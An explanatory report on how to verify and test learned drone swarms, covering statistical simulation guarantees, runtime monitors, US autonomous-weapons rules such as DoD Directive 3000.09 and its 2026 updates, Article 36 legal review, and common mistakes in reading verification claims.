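Statistical guarantees require only a simulator. If a system causes a collision in at least one mission in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n independent missions is at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. After that many simulated missions without a collision, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. For ten-minute missions, this takes about 500 hours of simulated flight. The number of missions needed is the same for two drones as for 5,000.

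Such a guarantee can be correct even when a system has unsafe states, as Bak and Tran's aircraft simulations show. A batch of 1.5 million encounters with no unsafe case would have correctly supported an unsafe rate below about two in a million, even though unsafe states existed. The guarantee also applies only to missions that resemble the simulated ones, and an opponent can deliberately create the rare unsafe encounters.

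Of these methods, a runtime monitor with a backup that isn't learned seems the most promising for collision avoidance, because its proof doesn't get larger as the policy network does. The proof can show that drones keep apart as long as the sensors and communication links work as assumed. None of the methods can show that a learned swarm will behave as intended against an opponent, which is closer to what weapons rules require.

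### What weapons rules require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), but that version may have been replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required yearly reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline is 3 September 2026. The update could change the policy significantly, according to the firm, so an assessor should check which version is in force.

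The 2023 directive requires weapons to go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. Verification means checking by any suitable method that a system meets its requirements, and a mathematical proof is not required. The testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to swarms because some behaviour may appear only when many drones interact. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests, and leaves risk and reliability thresholds to a senior official.

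The directive's idea of failure is much broader than a violated property in a verification tool, and includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, lost communications and human error. Reducing failure means bringing unintended engagements, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, down to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. A proof that drones never collide would therefore address only a small part of what the directive covers.

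A swarm counts as an autonomous weapon if its drones can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials generally have to approve such a system before formal development and again before fielding. If an operator selects the targets and the networks only fly the drones, the swarm is semi-autonomous and doesn't need this review, although the testing requirements still apply. A swarm of unarmed scouts falls outside the directive. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements.

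Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data, a requirement that conflicts with formal proof in practice. Retraining changes a network's weights, and a proof for the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. A swarm that relied on proofs would need a new proof after every update, or a monitor whose proof doesn't depend on the network.

Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the 2023 revision softened the standard. Testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons function as intended, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Statistical evidence fits the new wording better. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

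Current plans give more priority to speed. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered work on a new acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would also give a proposed command for autonomous systems its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation that wants the swarms could also run those tests.

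The closest international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, but it doesn't prescribe how to test one. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but the American directive separately requires a legal review of each weapon.

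### Common errors in reading verification claims

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to combine the best figures from different studies, as if a single proof had achieved them all.

"Verified" can also refer to different standards. A defence supplier may mean that the system passed its tests, while a tool developer means that a computation covered every starting state in an initial set. Asking for the initial set is a quick way to tell which is meant, because a test campaign doesn't have one.

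Product names can mislead too. In the competition's double pendulum problem, the controller called "more robust" violates its property, while the one called "less robust" satisfies its own. These verdicts don't show which controller is better, because the "more robust" controller's property sets tighter limits.

A proof that a system reaches a safe state doesn't show that it will stay there. JuliaReach verified that the unicycle is in its target region at ten seconds, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after that, and simulations show the unicycle arriving only at the last moment.

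An "unknown" verdict leaves open whether the system is safe. Another tool may still find a proof of safety, as CORA did for the quadrotor, but good simulation results don't justify reading the verdict as "probably safe". An assessor given this verdict should ask for a narrower initial set, a different tool or another kind of evidence.
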